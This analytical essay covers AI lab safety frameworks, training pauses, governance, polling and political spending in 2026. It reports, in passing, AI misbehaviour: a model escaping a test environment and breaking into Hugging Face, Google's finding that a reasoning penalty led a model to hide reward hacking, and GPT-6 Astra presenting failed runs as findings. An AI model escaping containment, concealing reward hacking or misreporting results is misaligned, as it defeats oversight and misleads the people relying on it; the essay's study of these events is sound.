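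Each revision made Anthropic's duties depend more on its own judgment or on what its rivals do. Some changes came just as a promise was about to become burdensome. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its third level of security to a model, it narrowed that level's requirements. The requirements no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

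The revisions also added some duties. Anthropic's 2026 version introduced regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. But in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng pointed out that the roadmap had no goal for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

The companies have a serious argument for tying their promises to their rivals' behavior. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) illustrates it with example numbers. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if that company reaches the most powerful systems first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But every company can believe this about itself, in which case none of them stops. A rule that holds only while competitors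 also hold back gives the least protection in a close race, when people would need it most.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 companies did slow down several times. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites both as signs of growing risk. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its newest model for two weeks and had put its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved resources toward safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

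The framework seems to have made some difference here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, "irrespective of deployment plans." OpenAI wrote that clause before it had such a model, and 16 months later it cited the threshold as one reason to slow down. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules, which it considered outdated. Astra was on the market by September 11.

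OpenAI paused a second time after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During that pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes to build up to full "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but concedes that it can't yet make its own as rigorous.

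By November 18 OpenAI had a fuller system, described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The reviewers answer to OpenAI. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, but under the 2025 framework the company's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those leaders. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often a review changes a decision.

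Anthropic acted without an incident prompting it. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

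Google follows a much less demanding rule. It doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before answering. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why with a small training run in which Google had accidentally applied such a penalty. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a longer safety report that Cheng quotes, gives the details. The model wrote 61% fewer words associated with "reward hacking", meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before.

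A company that breaks this rule can no longer tell what its own models are doing. Google therefore has a selfish reason to follow the rule even if no rival does, so a donor has little need to pay anyone to defend it.

### How much time the delays buy

Anthropic is postponing one training run by six weeks while its other research continues. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

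The 14-day wait should cause a longer delay if Anthropic keeps applying it. In Lifland's modeling, applying it throughout the period of rapid AI progress delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The two estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. They attribute the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

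Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first pictured Amodei slowing to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading the new essay.

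Some readers also doubted that the pause was real. A LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle if the company were faking the pause. Outsiders can't settle this without access to Anthropic's records.

### Do norms survive when they become costly?

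So far, norms have survived when following them delayed companies by days or weeks. Companies kept publishing frameworks, and states made this a legal requirement. OpenAI paused twice, once for about two weeks and once for 11 days. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. Other news may have moved the price, but investors clearly didn't punish the company much.

The most demanding promise was to stop development for as long as necessary, whatever rivals did. Anthropic dropped it, and OpenAI and Google allowed for rivals' behavior in their own commitments. No company has yet given up several months of progress for a voluntary rule. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but not always.

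Spending money to get a promise from an AI company can be worthwhile even if the promise will probably weaken, provided the danger is close. OpenAI adopted its safety framework in December 2023, revised it 16 months later, and started rewriting it 16 months after that. Suppose revisions continue at that rate and each has a 40% chance of removing a given clause. A clause adopted in January 2027 then has a 60% chance of surviving the revision due in spring 2028, but only about a 5% chance of surviving all six revisions by 2035. The later revisions should matter little to a donor who expects the dangerous period in 2027 and 2028, but a donor who expects it in the 2030s should prefer to fund work on laws or save the money for later.

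### Why outside influence may fade

Outsiders can influence company rules today partly because only a handful of companies matter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how a good practice can spread among them. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in.

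A better-documented case is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI had other reasons to act after its summer incidents, so imitation of Anthropic may explain only part of its decision.

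All of these routes depend on employees, whom companies badly want to hire and can't easily replace. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They warned that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." By September, after public warnings from former researchers and several resignations, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to staff at a meeting about a joint pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

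A researcher who threatens to resign has less influence over the company once AI can do her job. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will match the best human researchers in 2027, employees could lose much of their bargaining power by 2028. They would keep some, because they would still know things that regulators and journalists want to learn. Stock listings may also strengthen their position for a while, since employees who can sell their shares can better afford to quit. But a donor who saves money now to spend on AI labor later can't expect to restore this influence, because that labor will have weakened it in the first place.

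Chinese competition could also weaken company rules. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap closes, a rule that only American companies follow will cover less of the frontier, and their executives will have a stronger argument for abandoning it.

### Terms set before a stock listing

Anthropic's ownership rules were much easier to influence before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company amended its charter at the close of an early funding round to create a special class of stock for an independent trust. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to weigh the public's interest alongside the stockholders'.

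Anthropic published the final terms for public investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, less than four weeks before the stock began trading. Lichtenberg (2026) explains them in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining directors, which leaves public shareholders with at most 49.9%, however many shares they buy. The founders can give away nearly all their stock without losing control. They lose it only if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

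A donor who wanted stronger protection for the trust had to persuade Anthropic before the filing. She can't gain influence now by buying shares, even if her savings grow a hundredfold.

The trust's power has no expiry date, but it can be changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes rules under which a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the listing, raised the concern that stockholders could use this to override the trustees. If the same rule still applies and the founders' share counts toward it, nobody can reach such a majority without the founders. At a threshold of 75%, for example, the founders would need the support of about half the public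 vote. The trust's independence may therefore depend heavily on the seven founders, and a donor's remaining chance is to persuade them.

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that OpenAI has been planning a listing too. The company's history suggests that outsiders can affect how it is governed if they act early. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, after objections from civic groups and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It would be worth paying lawyers who know OpenAI's charter before the company files for a listing, but they would be much less useful afterwards.

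### Agreements between rivals

If no company can stop alone, companies could agree to stop together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

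US antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce can be illegal even if they mean well. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

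Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage firm commitments between rivals. OpenAI has promised to develop frontier standards with other companies "with or without government support", and its lawyers will presumably want those standards to avoid anything that looks like a shared production limit. A donor could pay antitrust lawyers to work out which forms of cooperation are safe and to ask regulators for guidance. This would cost little compared with a lobbying campaign. It needs to happen before the companies try to agree on anything, because a pause of a few weeks would end long before a court ruled on it.

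### What outside money can buy

Outsiders helped create the first frameworks by giving companies a workable idea, and that still seems possible. The AI Futures Project was writing about waiting periods, which it called "deployment lags", before Amodei proposed one, though nobody has shown that its work influenced him.

He preferred it to a much more demanding one from the same group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift most of that computing power away from making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that use at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. So far, companies have adopted only mild policies.

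Outside researchers can also find flaws in what companies propose. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Within two weeks, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) showed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how a company might cheat. For example, it could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text poorly and so might stay within the limit. The researchers still thought the proposal would be better than nothing.

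Evaluators are harder to hire on short notice. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, were each able to produce an independent report on the Hugging Face incident because they already had experts whom OpenAI was willing to let in. OpenAI's pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. These rules deserve attention now because later evaluators will probably start from them, and because a company can weaken a critical report by redacting it. Much of METR's evidence on Anthropic was redacted. A donor who saves may be able to run a thousand times as many AI-assisted tests in 2029, but only if the companies still let outsiders see their models and publish what they find.

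Whistleblower support means paying for a lawyer and perhaps some months of living costs for an employee who reports a broken promise. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. It released them from those terms soon after journalists reported the practice. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, but when people disagree, its internal safety group makes the decision.

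Such a fund can stay small because few people will use it, but it has to exist before someone needs it. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $2 million a year and has a 10% chance each year of exposing a serious breach that would otherwise stay hidden. Each exposure costs $20 million on average. If AI replaced half of the employees who might speak up and the chance fell to 5%, that average would double to $40 million. A donor whose savings had grown tenfold could easily afford that, but she would be too late to expose a 2027 breach while it could still be stopped.

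## Public opinion and elections

Voters can hold a company to its promises or push a legislator to support a law, but only if they still care when the decision comes. A donor who pays for a public campaign in 2027 needs to know how long its effect will last. She also needs to know what voters already think, because she gains little by persuading people who agree with her.

### Old worries, new attention

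Most Americans were worried about AI well before 2026. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. On both questions, public opinion is about where it was in 2023, despite three years of news and campaigning. But among adults under 30, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

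Support for regulation is broad and may still be growing. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points more than in December 2025, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters get similar answers. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a University of Southern California (USC) survey from the same month, in which 76% of respondents, and 73% of those who use AI every day, said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center got 65% on a similar question, though part of the difference may come from the change of pollster.

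People also say they want rules when the poll question mentions a drawback. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when told that it might give China the lead. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and these answers don't show that anyone would change their vote over AI.

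AI became a higher priority for the public in 2026. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, which 61% chose.

AI looks much less important when polls ask voters to choose a single issue. In July, Pew asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and AI didn't reach the 4% needed to appear in the main results (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving at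 most about three in ten for all other issues. Voters can therefore rank AI among their top five concerns and still vote entirely on the economy.

Politicians may have been slow to notice that voters had come to care about data centers. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues. By November, data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

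Nobody has shown that a donor's campaign caused this rise in attention. It coincided with OpenAI's security incidents, public warnings from AI researchers, and fights over data centers. Attention that tripled in ten months could also fall quickly. A donor therefore probably gets more from having a bill ready while voters' attention is high than from funding efforts to raise it further.

### Whose issue is AI?

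Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but majorities of both parties take the same side on every question in this table. Two rows come from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the USC survey, and two from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

| Share who say that | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
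| The government does too little to regulate AI (USC, October) | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| They lack confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, February) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| They lack confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, February) | 65% | 53% | 12 points |

The partisan gap in confidence in the government has reversed since 2024, when 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. A Democrat was president then, so people's answers may depend partly on who is in the White House. The gap over companies is more worrying because the two parties were within one point of each other in 2024.

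Even so, neither party has a clear advantage on AI policy. When Pew asked in July which party people agreed with on the issue, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. AI had by far the largest "neither" share of the 12 issues that Daniller and colleagues list. By comparison, 44% agreed with the Democrats and 30% with the Republicans on environment and climate policy.

The midterms may have started to change this. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, although most Republicans opposed one too. If Democrats run on AI again in 2028 because it worked in 2026, Republican politicians will have a reason to take the other side.

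### What party sorting cost climate policy

A concern shared by both parties can become a party position, as happened with climate change. In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with roughly two fifths of Republicans (Dunlap and McCright, *A Widening Gap*, 2008).

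Votes in Congress on pollution and climate also became more partisan. In 1990 large majorities of both parties voted for a clean air law that created a market in permits to emit the pollution that causes acid rain. In 2009 the House passed a similar market for greenhouse gases by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress passed a major climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans cut many of its clean energy tax credits, and no Democrat voted for the cuts.

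A policy that only one party supports has to wait until that party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress. Democrats have had that control in only three of the 23 Congresses since 1981. Even then, they avoided the Senate's 60-vote requirement for the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act only by using budget reconciliation, a special procedure for taxes and spending. That procedure would probably not be available for a law that licensed AI models or required safety tests.

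But agreement between the parties doesn't guarantee action. In July 1997, when voters were still evenly divided, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. An issue can also benefit from being associated with one party, because that party's leaders may give it time and money when they win. Climate advocates won hundreds of billions of dollars in funding this way in 2022.

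If voters sort by party on AI, the disadvantages will come before the advantages. Strong federal rules can't pass before 2029 without help from President Trump or Republicans in Congress, so a donor who wants them has good reason to fund efforts to win Republican support now, for example by giving to conservative groups that already favor regulation or helping a Republican sponsor get changes to a bill. If the first major vote in the new Congress divides along party lines, voters will learn which side their party is on.

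Donors may not be able to prevent this. Fossil fuel companies had strong reasons to fund opposition to climate policy, and Democratic leaders such as Al Gore had strong reasons to campaign on it. There is no way to test whether a better-funded group of Republican environmentalists would have made a difference in the 1990s.

### How fast persuasion fades

The best-known experiment on how long the effects of political advertising last took place in Texas in January 2006, ten months before an election for governor. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues worked with the campaign of the incumbent, Rick Perry, which spent about $2 million on television and radio. The researchers randomly chose when television advertising would start in each media market and how much would run, while a polling firm interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive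 Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) estimates that a heavy week of advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points, and that almost none of that gain remained a week later.

The experiment covered one well-known candidate at a time when few voters were thinking about the election, so effects elsewhere could last longer. But even if an advertisement's effect faded much more slowly, halving each week, less than a thousandth of it would remain after ten weeks. A donor who wants to influence the November 2028 election with television advertising should invest the money until the fall of 2028.

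*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones to estimate how mail, phone calls, door-to-door canvassing and advertising affect which candidate people choose in a general election. Its best estimate of the average effect is zero. For contact close to election day, the estimate is about one voter in 800. Early contact sometimes changed people's minds when researchers measured the effect right away, but the change had usually disappeared by the election. The paper has much less evidence on television and online advertising than on personal contact.

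The review did find that campaigns persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measure contests, where people can't simply follow their party. In a general election, a Republican who hears that the Democratic candidate is good on AI safety will usually still vote for the Republican, but the same message could decide someone's vote in a Democratic primary.

Some persuasion lasts for months. Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) describes a Florida experiment in which canvassers talked with each voter for about ten minutes about times when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Three months is still short for a donor planning years ahead, and paid canvassers can hold only a limited number of conversations, though AI chatbots might one day do this more cheaply.

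A donor should therefore buy most advertising just before a decision. An advertisement in a legislator's district can be useful before a vote in Congress even if voters forget it within weeks. Party loyalty may last much longer, because supporters keep hearing politicians repeat the party's position. The climate polls fit that explanation, but they are much weaker evidence than the advertising experiments because no researcher has randomly assigned an issue to a party.

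### What $79 million bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Most of the money came from two opposing networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First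 on condition that the money not be used in elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

The largest fight was in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Published spending totals for that race differ. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, about $23 million in total. Sledge gives $21.3 million for both networks, based on federal campaign finance records. Neither explains the difference. Rounding may account for some of it, and the two counts may include different affiliated groups or kinds of spending. If Leading the Future's $8.1 million is right, the lower total implies that Public First spent about $13 million. Bores lost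 even though, on either count, his supporters outspent the industry network by more than three to two.

The industry then became more cautious. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

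### Reading wins and losses

A super PAC's advertised win rate is nearly worthless as evidence of its influence, because the committee can raise it by giving small amounts to candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network that the AI industry copied. A Fairshake spokesman pointed to 86 wins in 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to backing losers.

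Losses in close races are more informative, but they don't prove that money had no effect, because super PACs, like lobbyists, spend most where they expect a hard fight. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, or she might have done better without it, because the money may have made it easier for Andrews to tie her to data centers. A donor can't tell from the result which of these happened.

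The Bores race is even harder to interpret because two large campaigns spent money on opposite sides. Public First's spending may have won Bores thousands of votes that Leading the Future's spending then took away. He may also have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. The result does show that the main target of a heavily funded industry campaign can lose without the seat going to an opponent of AI safety.

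Lasher's support for frontier AI laws makes Public First's spending to elect Bores less valuable to a safety donor. Suppose, using invented figures, that she values a member who has written such a law at 100 and one who merely supports such laws at 60. Electing Bores instead of Lasher is then worth 40 points to her. If $15 million raised Bores's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the expected gain was four points. The same increase against a committed opponent of regulation, whom she values at zero, would have been worth two and a half times as much. A donor should therefore consider the likely winner's views as well as her favorite's.

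Campaign spending can also frighten legislators who aren't on the ballot. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision won't show up in election results. White argues that much of these committees' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the midterms weakened it. Checking whether fewer legislators sponsor AI safety bills in 2027 than before the New York primary would be a better test than election results.

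### Forty of 41 ballot measures

On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The result fits polling from the spring, when seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area and 48% were strongly opposed (Jeffrey Jones, Gallup, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026).

The measures concerned buildings, so the results are weak evidence of what voters want from a law on frontier models. Someone might vote against a data center because of noise, water use or electricity bills and have no opinion on outside audits. The places that voted weren't a random sample, since a measure reaches the ballot only where people have organized. But organization alone doesn't easily explain a result as lopsided as 40 out of 41.

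A donor should be wary of taking credit for results like these, because measures that win almost everywhere would mostly have won without her. Freitas-Groff's simulations suggest that popular ideas also tend to return after a defeat, so one extra victory changes less in the long run. Her money would probably do more on a close measure, such as a statewide vote on testing AI models, where Kalla and Broockman's review suggests that campaigns can change minds.

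She also has to decide whether to join the fight against data center construction. The opposition is energetic and has voters' support, and slowing construction could slow AI development. The risk is that the issue becomes a Democratic cause, and the rest of AI safety does too.

### An allowance that money can't bring back

Hard money is the clearest example of something savings can't buy later. A donor may give a candidate up to $7,000 per cycle ($3,500 each for the primary and the general election), and any unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next cycle. In the break-even rule, *q* for an unused 2026 allowance is therefore zero, so saving is worse than spending now at any investment return.

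A donor who saves her money loses her contribution allowance one election cycle at a time, and the 2028 allowance is still available. The cap on contributions rises only with inflation. It is a crime to get around the cap by paying friends to donate in their own names, but she may openly ask them to give their own money.

A dollar of hard money should go further than a dollar given to a super PAC. Thing of Things' *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025) gives several reasons. Candidates pay less for advertising than outside groups do. They can spend according to their own polling and avoid paying for the same thing twice, whereas a super PAC has to guess what the campaign wants because the two can't coordinate. Members of Congress are also expected to raise money for their party, so a candidate who raises more may gain influence even if her seat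 is safe.

Super PAC money can also embarrass the candidate it supports. Thing of Things mentions Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with the backing of a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Flynn lost the primary, and voters may have seen him as a crypto candidate forced on them by an outsider.

Hard money still can't match super PACs in total spending. One reader of the newsletter Transformer compared $880,000 of hard money with $25 million of super PAC spending on AI-related races. Hard money would have to be about 28 times as effective per dollar to have the same total effect, which is hard to believe. Each donor could give at most $3,500 for the Bores primary, so matching Public First's $15 million would have taken nearly 4,300 donors giving the maximum.

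But a donor deciding what to do with her next $3,500 only needs hard money to be more effective than her other uses for it. If hard money is even twice as effective per dollar as super PAC money, she should give good candidates the legal maximum before giving a super PAC anything. This would take up little of a large budget. A donor with $10 million who gives the maximum to 20 candidates spends $140,000, or 1.4% of her budget.

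Campaign donations are more useful well before election day. Thing of Things notes that campaigns struggle to use unplanned money in the last six weeks, and that early donations appear in fundraising reports, which attract endorsements and further donations. A donor who gives $7,000 before the primary gets $3,500 back if the candidate loses the primary. Donations are also public, and one to a Democrat could keep the donor from getting a job in the Trump administration. Someone who hopes to work on AI policy there may do more good by not donating.

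### Did safety bills provoke the industry?

People who advise waiting sometimes argue that early AI bills did more harm than good by bringing the industry into politics. The timing fits that argument. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the Senate dropped the ban on state AI laws in July, and Leading the Future started in August. Leading the Future then spent more against Bores than on any competitive general election race. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs want to block state-by-state rules and defeat lawmakers who push for them.

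But the industry would probably have started a super PAC by 2026 anyway. It wanted Congress to override state laws, so it needed allies there whether or not New York passed one. It also had a model in Fairshake, which claimed credit for defeating a hostile senator, Sherrod Brown, in 2024. State bills seem to have influenced when the industry's super PAC started and whom it attacked more than whether it existed.

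A donor should still count retaliation as part of a bill's cost. If a $2 million campaign for a bill leads companies to spend an extra $5 million against its sponsors, and the donor's allies have to match that, the bill costs $7 million. The cost will be lower if the industry's spending helps the candidates it targets, as it may have in South Carolina. It will also be lower if the bill has many sponsors from both parties, because a super PAC can't easily punish them all.

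Waiting would not necessarily avoid the fight. Leading the Future still has $20 million, and its donors can give more before 2028. If safety donors stop funding bills and candidates, the industry can spend that money on electing friendly legislators without needing to defend itself. The crypto industry helped defeat Brown in 2024, but he won an Ohio Senate seat this year after it spent $64 million to stop him. Legislators deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill in 2027 have both his return and Bores's defeat to consider.

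## Which governance work AI labor can take over

A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill in 2027 will receive research, draft text, constituent letters and meeting requests. AI can already write most of this material, but it can't make her read it or agree to a meeting. The share of the work that AI can do, *s* in the break-even rule, is therefore much higher for a memo than for a meeting. How much a donor gains by saving for automated research labor depends on how the groups they fund divide their time between writing and meetings.

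To replace an analyst, an AI has to write memos that are as good as the analyst's and that also have the same effect on the people who receive them.

### Research, monitoring and drafting

Epoch AI, whose work resembles a policy think tank's, has tested how well AI can do its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

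That doesn't mean AI saved 65% of the labor. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results had an employee submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and someone who knew the subject had to catch the mistake. Suppose a study takes an analyst ten days and AI can draft it in an hour. If she needs four days to check and repair the draft, AI has saved about 60% of her time, but if she has to start again, it has saved her none.

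Three weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six newer models, and again none met Epoch's standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in less than a month. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let AI do all the checking.

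AI is likely to replace analysts one task at a time. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The models generally did best on clearly defined tasks and worst on those that called for judgment. A group can already hand AI most of the work of comparing the reporting deadlines in 30 state bills, but it can't yet do the same with deciding which of those bills deserves a campaign.

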